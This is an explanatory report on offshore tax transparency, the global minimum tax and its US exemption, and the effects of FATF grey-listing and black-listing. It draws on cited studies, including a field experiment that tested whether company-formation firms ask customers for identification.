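According to Parrinello, taxpayers failed to report more than 90% of offshore financial wealth before the reforms. The most encouraging estimate of progress since then comes from Denmark. Researchers with access to the Danish tax administration's data estimated that automatic exchange had closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap, the tax that Danes owed on foreign wealth but didn't pay. Unreported Danish offshore wealth fell by two-thirds. If every country had done as well, the unreported share would have dropped from about 90% to about 30%.

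Parrinello, writing for the EU Tax Observatory, the research group that produced much of this evidence, does not expect every country to match Denmark. Some tax offices receive poorer data or lack the staff to use it. The group's preliminary comparison for tax havens shows that they report about 40% less wealth than they are thought to hold. This gap is uncertain because nobody observes the true total, but it is too large to ignore. Even when wealth is reported, officials have to use the reports before it brings in any tax.

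The campaign's reach depends largely on how seriously havens enforce the standard. In a 2023 study that Parrinello summarises, Alstadsæter and colleagues found that strong enforcement raised the amount of money returning home by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response. The OECD's reviews also found that practice lags behind the law. They judged that 97% of 118 jurisdictions had the necessary laws fully or substantially in place, but that only 63% of the 108 whose practice they had assessed were on track.

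Companies are harder to trace than individuals. In a sample of 16 countries, they held 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the wealth. About half of that wealth belonged to active companies, and banks don't have to disclose who owns those. Tax offices could match between 82% and 96% of accounts held directly by individuals, but 60% of those held by passive companies in Denmark and Great Britain.

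Banks can also pass their reporting duty to others. Bomare and Collin studied leaked records from a large bank in the Isle of Man and found that for 81% of the wealth of clients from participating countries, the duty fell on funds, trust companies and wealth managers instead of the bank. Clients controlled some of these entities that were supposed to report on them. Parrinello recommends that banks report every account they maintain, because they have more reputation to lose and already collect much of the information under anti-money-laundering rules.

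Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, estimate that offshore wealth stayed at around 7% of the world's household financial wealth from 2001 to 2023. In 2011 an unchanged share was a bad sign, because most of the money was still hidden. It is a much weaker sign of tax evasion now. Holding money abroad is legal, and the Danish customer can keep hers in Luxembourg indefinitely as long as she pays Danish tax on the income.

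The OECD cites research that links the new standard to a 20% fall in investments held in international financial centres. The total may have stayed stable despite this fall partly because money moved to places that the research did not count as havens. Godar and Vergara found that Switzerland's share had fallen since 2006, while the shares of Asian centres, the United Kingdom and the United States had risen.

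The OECD also reports that governments have raised more than €135 billion through voluntary disclosure schemes and other action on offshore evasion. It dates this revenue from when countries committed to automatic exchange, but *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* counts the same sum from 2009. Some of the revenue must then come from the earlier treaties, or from taxpayers who came forward because they expected the new system.

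### The United States and the countries that receive no data

The United States is the world's largest financial centre and does not take part in the Common Reporting Standard. Under FATCA, its own law, foreign banks report their American customers to the US government. Only some countries have agreements that oblige the United States to send information in return. Even those countries receive less than they send, because American banks are not required to identify or report the people behind company accounts.

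Latin America is the most exposed region, since its residents hold 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States, compared with 13% for residents of Europe and Central Asia. On paper, some form of automatic exchange covers 76% of Latin American offshore wealth. Godar and Vergara calculate that this figure drops to 44% if the region's US holdings are in practice mostly secret.

Many poorer countries have a different problem. A country normally has to send data to receive any, so it must make its own banks collect the information, then transmit it securely and protect what it gets in return. Some tax administrations can't afford this. The table gives Godar and Vergara's estimates of how much wealth falls outside both FATCA and the common standard as a result.

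| Home region of the owners | Share of their offshore wealth outside automatic exchange |
|---|---|
| North America, Europe and Central Asia | close to 0% |
| South Asia | 12% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 26% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 37% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 48% |

Most countries that stay out for this reason gain nothing from it. Godar and Vergara suggest that rich countries should help them join, or send the poorest ones data without asking for any in return. They single out Europe, because residents of sub-Saharan Africa keep 84% of their offshore wealth in Switzerland and other European centres.

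More developing countries are joining the automatic exchange of account data. The OECD counts 54 of them among the 129 members that have committed to it, and 41 of the 54 have started. Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Armenia began in 2025. Developing countries now receive data on 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion, according to RegFollower.

A customer can also mislead his bank about where he lives. Several countries sell citizenship, for as little as $100,000, and a bank that sees the new passport may send its report to the wrong government. Langenmayr and Zyska found that after countries introduced such schemes, tax-haven deposits recorded as coming from those countries rose by about 50%. The owners of the added deposits most likely lived elsewhere.

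### Houses and crypto-assets

The Common Reporting Standard covers financial accounts, so people can avoid it by holding other assets. Some people bought houses as it came into force. Researchers at the EU Tax Observatory estimate that about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or about $45 billion, went into property in the United Kingdom. Money had moved from one haven to another in the 2009 campaign, but this time it moved into a different kind of asset in a country that was applying the rules.

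An agreement on property now exists but has few members. Zagaris (2025), in *26 Jurisdictions Agree to Implement International Transparency Framework on Real Estate*, reports that 26 jurisdictions intend to exchange only the information they have readily available on who owns real estate. No bank or other third party has to compile this information in a standard form, so a country with poor land records will have little to send.

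The rules for crypto-assets have gone further. Under the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, which the OECD completed in 2023, exchanges, brokers and other service providers do what banks do under the older standard. They determine each customer's tax residence and report purchases, sales and certain transfers to their own tax authority, which passes the data on.

Argentina's decision to join the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) brought the number of committed jurisdictions to 77, according to iProUP's *La Argentina intercambiará datos fiscales de criptomonedas*. The first exchanges are due in 2027, though Switzerland will start in 2028 and Argentina has until September 2029. The early members include a well-known haven, the Cayman Islands, which have applied the framework since January 2026. Mondaq's *2027 CRS, FATCA And CARF Deadlines* gives 30 June 2027 as the date for their first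 reports.

Unlike bank deposits, crypto-assets can be kept in a wallet that the owner controls, with no service provider to report the balance. Tax authorities have to wait until the owner buys, sells or exchanges them through a company that the framework covers. The system therefore works only if enough of the large exchanges are in participating countries.

### How the minimum tax reaches an uncooperative haven

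Exchanging information does little to stop multinationals from booking profits in havens, because they can do so openly and often legally. The 15% minimum tax lets other countries collect the tax that a haven does not. It applies to large multinational groups and is calculated separately for each country where a group operates. *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), from GGI, an alliance of accounting and law firms, describes the method.

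Suppose a group makes €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%, ten percentage points below the minimum. The rules exclude some profit in proportion to the staff and physical assets that the group really has there. If that exclusion is €20 million, the group owes a top-up of 10% on the other €80 million, which is €8 million. Three charging rules determine who collects it:

- Under a domestic top-up tax, the haven can collect the money itself.
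- If it doesn't, the country of the parent company collects it under the income inclusion rule.
- If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

The group owes €8 million in each case, so a haven that refuses to tax its customers now gives away the revenue without protecting them. If enough other countries apply the rules, a haven gains nothing by refusing to take part, unlike the last haven in Elsayyad and Konrad's model. More than 60 countries had implemented the tax by August 2026, according to GGI.

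In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, Speck (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the Pillar 2 minimum tax, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave. It is an odd result for a campaign against tax havens, since the havens end up with much of the money. But multinationals pay more and have less reason to book profits there.

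Speck also asks whether countries will now compete through regulation and tax incentives instead of low rates. The rules leave room for that because they treat certain refundable credits more favourably than ordinary tax cuts. A haven could collect the top-up tax and return some of it to the same companies as a credit.

### The exemption for American companies

The United States has not adopted these rules. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from two of the three charging rules, the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. Their stated reason, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), was that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. A proposed American "revenge tax", section 899, had also been a threat. Congress dropped it before the G7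 announced the deal, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026).

On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that the 147 members of the Inclusive Framework, the body that negotiates the rules, had accepted the exemption. It applies to financial years from the start of 2026. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but the accounting firm RSM notes that only the United States qualified at the time.

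The exemption leaves domestic top-up taxes alone, so its effect depends on what the haven does. In the example above:

| Does the haven charge its own top-up tax? | Parent in a country that applies the rules | Parent in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The haven collects €8 million | The haven collects €8 million |
| No | The parent's country collects €8 million | Nobody collects the top-up, and only American tax on foreign income remains |

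Ireland, for example, still charges the domestic top-up tax. Its Finance Bill of November 2026 writes the exemption into Irish law, but American groups will continue to pay that tax, as Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026) explains.

One can see the January package as a rescue of the rules, since the United States was not going to adopt them and a retaliatory tax might have driven other countries to abandon them too. American groups still pay tax on their foreign profits. Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, note that the American rate on this income was zero before 2018 and is now about 14%, close to the global minimum, and that it has applied to more income since January 2026. JD Supra's *What a relief* reports that the Inclusive Framework also recognised that other countries might introduce similar systems. Grant Thornton notes that exempt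 groups must still file returns wherever the rules apply, and that members plan to check whether the arrangement treats everyone fairly. Debevoise gives 2029 as the deadline for a reassessment.

Others think the package badly weakens the tax. The undertaxed profits rule was meant for countries that would not apply the minimum themselves, and the United States, the most powerful of them, has secured an exemption from it. Morning Star's *Britain losing £600m a year from US exemption* (2026) reports that a committee of the British parliament confirmed an official estimate that the exemption will cost the United Kingdom about £600 million a year. That leaves £1.6 billion in revenue, so Britain loses more than a quarter of what it would have collected. Armitage and Perez think the deal may also encourage companies to locate in the United States. If many did, or if more countries obtained the same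 exemption, the two rules would cover fewer groups.

The minimum tax still changes what havens do, despite the lost revenue. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda were still expecting their windfalls in November 2026, ten months after the exemption took effect. The greater danger is a haven whose customers are mostly American. Before 2026, abolishing its top-up tax would have saved them nothing, because another country would have collected the money. Now it might save them money, depending on how much American tax they would owe instead.

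## What does a money-laundering blacklist do to a country?

Other countries can collect the minimum tax that a haven refuses to charge, but they can't investigate its banks on its behalf. Governments that want to stop money laundering therefore need each country to enforce the rules at home.

The FATF, which the G7 countries founded to promote such rules, is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. It relies mainly on its grey and black lists. There is good evidence that listing a country drives away foreign capital and some evidence that it leads to changes in the country's laws. Little is known about whether it reduces money laundering.

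### From evaluation to countermeasures

The procedure starts with the FATF's 40 recommendations, which set out what governments should do, such as making terrorist financing a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. They have no legal force until a government writes them into its own law.

Experts from other countries then carry out a mutual evaluation, a process that *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes. A team of about five people, including specialists in law, finance and policing, studies the country's system and visits for around ten working days. The team judges whether the required laws exist and whether they work in practice, which makes it harder for a country to comply only on paper. At least 27 weeks later, the FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting and decide its final wording. In the current round of evaluations,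 each country also receives a list of priority reforms to complete within three years.

The FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its grey list. The country's government commits to an action plan with deadlines. Once the government has substantially completed the plan, inspectors visit to check that the reforms are real. The FATF updates its lists every February, June and October.

The black list is for countries with more serious weaknesses, especially those that do not cooperate. The FATF asks every state to make its banks apply enhanced due diligence (closer checks on customers and payments) when they deal with a black-listed country. In the worst cases it also asks for countermeasures. States should then refuse to let the country's banks open branches and ban new correspondent relationships, in which a bank holds an account for a foreign bank and makes payments on its behalf.

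In June 2026 the grey list had 22 jurisdictions, including the newly added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq. On 30 October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, leaving 18. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that the black list still consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Only North Korea and Iran face countermeasures, but Myanmar may face them too if it makes no further progress by February 2027. The FATF has given Vietnam, which is on the grey list, the same deadline for tangible improvements.

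An earlier list had no grey stage. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF named 23 "non-cooperative countries and territories", among them the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Russia. It had removed them all by October 2006. Myanmar was the last to leave, and it is now back on the black list.

### Two years on the grey list

Côte d'Ivoire joined the grey list on 25 October 2024, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Its action plan covered financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. Over the next 20 months the government supervised banks more closely, gave officials better access to information on who owns companies and cooperated more with foreign investigators. The police made more use of financial intelligence, and money-laundering investigations and prosecutions increased.

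On 19 June 2026 the FATF decided that Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed its plan. Inspectors then visited, and the FATF removed the country from its list on 30 October, two years and five days after adding it.

Monaco, one of the richest places in the world, took slightly longer to get off the grey list. It was listed in June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), and removed on the same day as Côte d'Ivoire, according to Brodie's *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* (2026).

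These demands were much harder to meet with paperwork alone than the OECD's 2009 requirement that tax havens sign 12 treaties. Côte d'Ivoire had to show prosecutions as well as laws. But an inspection only shows what is happening at the time, and a government has less reason to keep prosecuting once its country is off the list.

### Why banks act on the lists

Some countries have written the black list into their own law. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that British banks and other regulated firms must apply enhanced due diligence to every customer established in a black-listed country. The regulations refer directly to the FATF's list, so when an FATF plenary changes the list, these firms' legal obligations change too.

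The grey list has much less legal force than the black list. Until 30 June 2026 the British rule covered a broader category of "high-risk third countries", but it now applies only to countries on the black list. American banks have no general duty to apply enhanced checks to customers from grey-listed countries, and according to The National Law Review, the FATF expressly says it does not ask for such checks.

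Many banks use automated systems that sort countries by risk, and Lagarda and Verastegui explain that banks typically update these systems when the FATF publishes its lists. A new listing can then lead to closer monitoring, lower lending limits or the end of a correspondent relationship. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that this market pressure gives the lists their power. When a credible international body identifies a country as risky, banks and investors may restrict that country's access to capital, which gives its government a reason to comply.

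Suppose a New York bank earns $60,000 a year from making payments for a small foreign bank and spends $20,000 on checking them. If the foreign bank's country joins the grey list and the checks now cost $70,000, the account loses money and the New York bank closes it. This is called de-risking, and it can happen even when the small bank has done nothing wrong and the New York bank doesn't suspect it. A larger bank in the same country that brings in $1 million a year keeps its account.

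De-risking also makes the lists cheap for the FATF's members to use. They pay for evaluations and meetings, while private banks and their customers bear most of the cost of the pressure on listed countries. In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, by contrast, a high-tax country has to pay havens to close.

### How much capital stays away

Countries on the grey list differ from others in many ways, and some would have lost foreign capital in any case. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, tried to separate the effect of listing from everything else. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the list. Their basic equation is:

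Inflowᵢₜ = α·Listedᵢₜ + β·Controlsᵢₜ + μᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here i is the country, t is the quarter, and Inflow is foreign capital inflow as a percentage of GDP. Listed is 1 from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it, because investors may see the decision coming or react late. μᵢ allows for permanent differences between countries, and α is the effect of listing.

The hard part was choosing the controls. With different versions and combinations of each variable, there were 2,842 candidates, from American interest rates to credit ratings. Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a machine-learning method that chooses the coefficients βⱼ to minimise

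average squared error + λ·Σ|βⱼ|

The second term penalizes the use of many variables and reduces the coefficients of those that explain little to exactly zero. Kida and Paetzold ran lasso once to find what predicts capital flows and again to find what predicts listing. They then estimated α with an ordinary regression that included every variable selected in either run. This makes the regression less likely to omit a variable such as a falling credit rating, which might both scare off investors and precede a listing.

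Listing reduced capital inflows by an estimated 7.6% of GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%). In an economy that produces $25 billion a quarter, that would be $1.9 billion less foreign capital in each quarter around the listing. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans and trade credit fell by similar amounts.

Other researchers found smaller effects or none. The table compares this estimate with those of Kudrle, Balakina and colleagues, Collin and colleagues, Morse, and Lagarda and Verastegui. The first four rows are based on Kida and Paetzold's summary of the earlier studies.

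| Study | Countries and years | Change linked to listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, 2000–2015 | No consistent effect on bank inflows, but higher outflows |
| Collin and colleagues | Countries on the SWIFT payment network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received, no consistent change in payments sent |
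| Morse | 39 countries, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows down by 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows down by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 2000–2024 | Capital inflows down by 2.3% of quarterly GDP, bank inflows by 1.8% |

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Kida and Paetzold found that inflows dropped sharply when a country was listed and then recovered, so a study using annual averages could miss much of the fall. Kudrle's result is still awkward for the FATF because he studied tax havens during the years of the non-cooperative list, when one might have expected the list to hurt them.

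Kida and Paetzold's estimate is probably too high. Listings account for only about 0.7% of their observations. The estimated loss also depends on how many quarters they count as part of the event. It is 4.8% of GDP with one quarter on either side and 8.2% with four. Lagarda and Verastegui used related methods on more recent data and found an effect less than a third as large. They put the cost, spread over a year and including the capital that left, at around 1% of GDP, which is still a lot of money for a list that doesn't forbid any payments.

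Lagarda and Verastegui also looked for a sudden break in inflows in the quarter when the FATF published its decision. A slow economic decline could not easily cause such a break. Inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP that quarter, which is the best evidence that the listing itself matters, although other events in the same three months could have contributed. Countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list. Rebuilding a correspondent relationship that a bank has closed takes time and money.

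*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a working paper by Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), questions whether market pressure explains the FATF's influence at all. Their later study, which Lagarda and Verastegui cite, shows that estimates of the financial damage depend on which countries are included and how a listing is defined. Governments might reform for other reasons, such as embarrassment or fear of the black list. A finance minister who expects to lose capital may also act on that belief, even if the loss never comes.

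### Laws passed and laundering prevented

Countries on the grey list do carry out reforms. Ten left it between October 2025 and October 2026, each after completing an action plan and passing an inspection. The first four were Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa (FATF, 2025). Some of these governments might have passed similar laws without the pressure, and the countries most able to reform are also the most likely to leave. But the action plans are specific and have deadlines, so the list probably made some difference.

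It is less clear how deep the reforms go. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. According to the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, quoted in the Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, evaluators rated 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the world's least developed countries as having low effectiveness.

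A rating measures how well banks, police and courts perform. Even a good one would not show that criminals launder less money, because nobody knows how much gets past these institutions. Lagarda and Verastegui say their findings concern pressure on the formal financial system, not whether laundering or other crime has fallen.

The lost capital is a poor substitute for that missing figure because it includes money for factories and government bonds as well as the proceeds of crime. Honest investors may even leave first, since criminals are often less sensitive to cost.

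Some of the money probably moves to channels that officials see less clearly. Kida and Paetzold found that "net errors and omissions", the part of a country's international accounts that statisticians can't explain, rose slightly when countries joined the grey list. This suggests that some capital went through informal channels, but not enough to explain the whole fall. Collin and colleagues found no drop in payments between pairs of grey-listed countries. Lagarda and Verastegui's currency data do not cover money-transfer businesses or stablecoins (crypto-assets that track the value of an ordinary currency).

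Crime statistics don't show how much laundering is prevented either. Thomson said that about 70% of the victims of scam compounds, where criminal gangs hold many of their workers by force and make them defraud people online, never report the crime. Researchers have tested whether the firms that set up companies ask customers for identification, but those tests measure how well one safeguard works, not how much laundering it prevents.

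### Who ends up on the lists

Critics accuse the FATF of listing weak countries and sparing powerful ones. No G7 country has ever been on its lists. The United States, for example, lets banks hold company accounts without identifying the people behind them, but this has never put it at risk of foreign banks cutting ties. Kida and Paetzold describe listing as a case-by-case process with debate and repeated extensions, which leaves room for bargaining.

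The FATF defends its lists by saying that it evaluates every country against the same standards and lists those with strategic deficiencies. Wealth doesn't guarantee protection, since Monaco was on the grey list and the FATF (2026) added Kuwait in February. South Africa was also on the list, despite being a FATF member. But none of these countries has nearly as much influence as the United States. The FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and plans to publish it in December, so readers will soon be able to compare the findings with their consequences.

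The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and extended the suspension in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Russia is on neither FATF list. Suspension keeps it out of the FATF's meetings but does not require foreign banks to do anything, whereas blacklisting would automatically trigger enhanced checks in Britain.

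This distinction is defensible because the lists are supposed to measure controls on illicit finance, and listing a country to punish an invasion would make the other listings look political too. The FATF also normally decides by consensus, and several of its members have close ties with Moscow, so an outsider can't easily tell whether Russia stays off the black list because its controls are adequate or because those members would block a listing.

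The harm to poor countries is better documented. Lagarda and Verastegui found that listing cut bank inflows by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies, compared with 0.9% in advanced ones. They also cite De Koker and colleagues, who linked listing to lower development aid and less lending by international institutions. De-risking can also make it harder for migrants to send money home, because banks earn little from small remittances relative to the cost of checking them.

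The FATF has responded with exemptions and gentler procedures. In June 2026 it changed Recommendation 6 so that sanctions would not block humanitarian aid or goods for basic human needs (FATF, 2026). In October it agreed on tailored assessments for countries with little administrative capacity, which should let them focus on the most important reforms. It also says that enhanced checks on Myanmar should not disrupt aid, legitimate charities or remittances.

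These changes help banks that are unsure what the rules allow, but they do less for banks that close accounts because the accounts lose money. The New York bank in the example would still lose $10,000 a year even if the FATF told it to keep remittances flowing. Britain's decision to stop requiring enhanced checks for countries outside the black list addresses the cost more directly.

### Why Iran and North Korea have not given way

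Suppose a government weighs only what the country would gain if foreign banks came back, the chance that they would return after it reformed, and the political and economic burden of the reforms. It has reason to comply if the gain multiplied by the chance is greater than the burden. For Côte d'Ivoire, the gain was probably large compared with the burden, and the chance that banks would return was fairly high.

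Iran has a low p. According to Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns*, compliance could improve its access to financial services but would not automatically lift American sanctions. Many foreign banks would presumably stay away while those sanctions lasted. The conflict with the United States and the American naval blockade make a quick return even less likely.

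The reforms would also hurt the interests of Iran's rulers. The FATF wants Iran to criminalize terrorist financing in line with FATF standards and to freeze assets linked to terrorism, which could affect armed groups that Iran supports. President Masoud Pezeshkian has argued for more cooperation because the restrictions damage the economy, but hardliners oppose him. Iran agreed to an action plan in 2016 and has not completed most of it, despite countermeasures since February 2020.

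The pressure has had some effect. Iran has resumed contact with the FATF and set up a framework for receiving foreign requests to freeze assets. It has also moved to join the treaties on organised crime and terrorist financing, though with reservations that the FATF considers too broad.

Meanwhile, Iran has found ways to trade without banks. A Reuters investigation, cited by Rudaw, found that at least $2 billion worth of military equipment had entered the country since January 2025. The parties settled 97% of the transactions Reuters reviewed "without currency transfer". Military purchases are not typical of the economy, and an importer of medicine still needs a bank. But the blacklist may have the least effect on the officials with the most influence over compliance.

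The North Korean state itself carries out much of the activity the rules are meant to stop. HeadTopics' *FATF Perbarui Daftar Yurisdiksi Berisiko Tinggi Tanpa Perubahan* (2026) reports that the FATF, in its latest statement, warned about North Korea's use of shell companies, crypto-assets and cyber techniques to avoid sanctions. To apply the FATF's recommendations, the government would have to investigate its own agencies and give up the income they bring in. North Korea has also already lost most normal banking access, so other countries have little left to take away.

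Countermeasures can still be useful against a government that will never comply, because they make it harder for its banks to reach the rest of the financial system. The FATF says the black list is meant to protect that system. By that standard, the list's success depends on how much North Korean and Iranian money still gets through, which is as hard to measure as laundering elsewhere.

### Crypto companies based elsewhere

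A blacklist of countries works less well when a business can easily move to another country. According to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Releases Outcomes of February Plenary* (2026), the FATF announced a report on the risks of offshore virtual asset service providers, which are exchanges and other crypto companies that serve customers in one country from a base in another.

The country where a crypto-asset company is based has little reason to supervise it strictly if the customers and victims live elsewhere. The customers' own government has more reason to act but may lack the power. If the FATF put the host country on the grey list, foreign banks would look more closely at payments to its banks, but crypto-assets can reach the company without passing through any bank. The company could also move to another country. Officials have a better chance of intervening when someone converts crypto-assets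 into ordinary money, so the exchanges that cash out ransoms are especially important.

In October 2026 the FATF agreed to review countries with "materially important" crypto sectors and to follow up faster with those that fall short. The Tribune reports that the FATF will publish the results in June and October 2027. Choosing countries by the size of their crypto business is sensible, but an exchange that doesn't like the results could move to a country outside the review, much as depositors moved to havens without treaties after 2009.

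The review is also slow compared with the crimes it is meant to prevent. Thomson gave the example of Thailand, where criminals can move stolen money out of the financial system within three to five minutes, while victims take an average of 20 hours to notice the fraud.

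## Do states that sign up apply the rules?

FATF evaluations are one way to find out whether a country applies its laws. A simpler way is to write to firms that set up companies, ask to buy a company, and see whether they check who the customer is. Three political scientists did this on a large scale in 2010 and 2011. They found that firms in small tax havens followed the international rules much more often than firms in the rich countries that had promoted those rules.

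### How an owner disappears

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, hold a bank account and sue. A shell company is little more than this legal identity, with no employees and no products. A customer can form one online within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Most shell companies are lawful. But in a post about *Global Shell Games*, Sharman cites a 2011 review of 213 large corruption cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts.

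In December 2009 officials in Bangkok searched a plane and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and nobody had recorded who controlled the company, according to *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's 2012 paper on their experiment. A New Zealand court convicted the company's director, Lu Zhang, of 74 counts of giving a false address, but soon released her because she knew nothing of any other crime. Everything else the firm behind the company had done was legal in New Zealand, according to the three researchers' later book, also called *Global Shell Games*.

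A chain of companies makes the owner harder to find. Suppose a minister uses bribe money to buy a flat in London. A Delaware company owns the flat, a British Virgin Islands company owns the Delaware company, and a Panamanian company owns the British Virgin Islands company. British police have to ask for help in three places, one after another. If the firm that formed any of the three companies never identified its customer, the police can't trace the owner any further. One such firm told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

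The law also has to define an owner. Britain counts anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or significant influence in some other way, according to Barnes Law's *Behind Every Company Is A Person* (2026). Five relatives with 20% each might all stay off the register. From July 2027 the EU will count anyone with 25% or more and multiply the shares along a chain of companies, according to Legal 500's *Changes To The Transparency Register In Germany Effective July 2027* (2026). A woman with half of a holding company that owns 60% of a business will then count as a 30% owner. German law currently leaves her out in general, because half of the holding company doesn't give her control of it.

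The FATF's standard requires each country to make sure that its authorities can quickly obtain accurate information on who owns and controls companies, but each country can choose how. When Findley and his co-authors wrote, they knew of only one company registry, Jersey's, that recorded beneficial owners. In practice, identifying owners fell to corporate service providers, which are the law firms, accountants and specialist businesses that form companies for customers. Providers should ask customers for proof of identity, preferably a certified copy of a passport, and keep it on file. This works only if the government licenses providers, inspects them and punishes those that don't ask for identification. Many governments, including the American one, did not license them.

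### Seven thousand emails

The researchers sent 7,466 inquiries to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. No official list of providers existed, so they found the firms through Google. These were 1,785 firms in the United States, 444 in other OECD countries, 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in other developing countries. Most of the American firms formed a separate sample.

The emails came from 21 invented consultants. Each said he wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his business confidential, and asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he would need. If a consultant's native language was not English, the researchers added a couple of mistakes to his email to make it more convincing.

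The rest of the email varied at random. The baseline customer came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. A second lived in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea, and advised on government procurement. A third was a Lebanese, Pakistani, Palestinian or Yemeni citizen in Saudi Arabia who worked for Muslim charities, which international guidelines treated as a sign of possible terrorist financing. Other versions kept the baseline story but cited the FATF's rule, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. Because each firm received a randomly chosen version, the researchers could attribute systematic differences in the replies to the wording.

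Two people independently classified every reply. A provider complied fully if it demanded a certified copy of an official photo identity document, and partially if it accepted something weaker. It failed if it offered a company without asking for any documents. The researchers never bought a company.

In 22% of replies, providers required no identification, and 48% of replies fell short of the full standard. The study's "Dodgy Shopping Count" is the average number of providers a customer would have to approach to be offered an untraceable company. It equals 1 divided by the share of all approaches, including unanswered ones, that end in such an offer.

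| Location of provider | Approaches needed | Share ending in an offer without identification |
|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 | 4.0% |
| Other developing countries | 12 | 8.3% |
| Developed countries | 7.8 | 12.8% |

No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas or the Seychelles offered a company without identification. The separate American sample had a count of 10.9, but only because 77% of approaches there got no answer. Of the American replies, 41.5% included no request for documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 American firms demanded certified documents. Among countries that received at least 25 approaches, only Kenya had providers that sold untraceable companies more readily than American incorporation services did. Firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada, the states that sell the most companies to foreigners, were among the worst.

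Providers took surprisingly little notice of who was asking. The table shows the results for the international sample, as percentages of all approaches.

| Customer | No identification required | Certified identification required | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Cites the FATF's rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Mentions penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
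| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

The apparent terrorist had more trouble than the others, although one provider offered to form his company anonymously for an extra $25. The procurement adviser from a corrupt country could get an untraceable company as easily as the Dane. About 33% of the firms that replied to the adviser demanded certified documents, against 34% for the baseline customer. These figures hardly support the claim by Findley and his co-authors that providers who answered him were less likely to demand them. Most of the drop in the table comes from firms that didn't answer. The offer of extra money looks more damaging, since only 28% of the firms that replied to it asked for certified documents.

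Telling providers about the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance was probably not the problem. Threatening them with the FATF had little effect either. But when emails to American firms mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the share that offered a company without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Firms evidently worry more about an enforcer with power over them than about an international body.

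### How far to trust the emails

Non-replies are hard to interpret, because a provider might ignore a customer it finds suspicious. The researchers therefore wrote again, under a new name, to every firm that had never replied, and asked only whether it was still in business. More than 90% ignored that message too. This suggests that most non-replies were due to indifference, though the lower reply rate for the apparent terrorist shows that some firms were screening customers.

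A provider that offers a company by email might still ask for a passport at the point of payment, and the new company would still need a bank willing to open an account. There is a little evidence from real purchases. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes how an American radio journalist bought one company in Belize and another in Delaware. The Belize firm identified its customer, but the Delaware firm did not.

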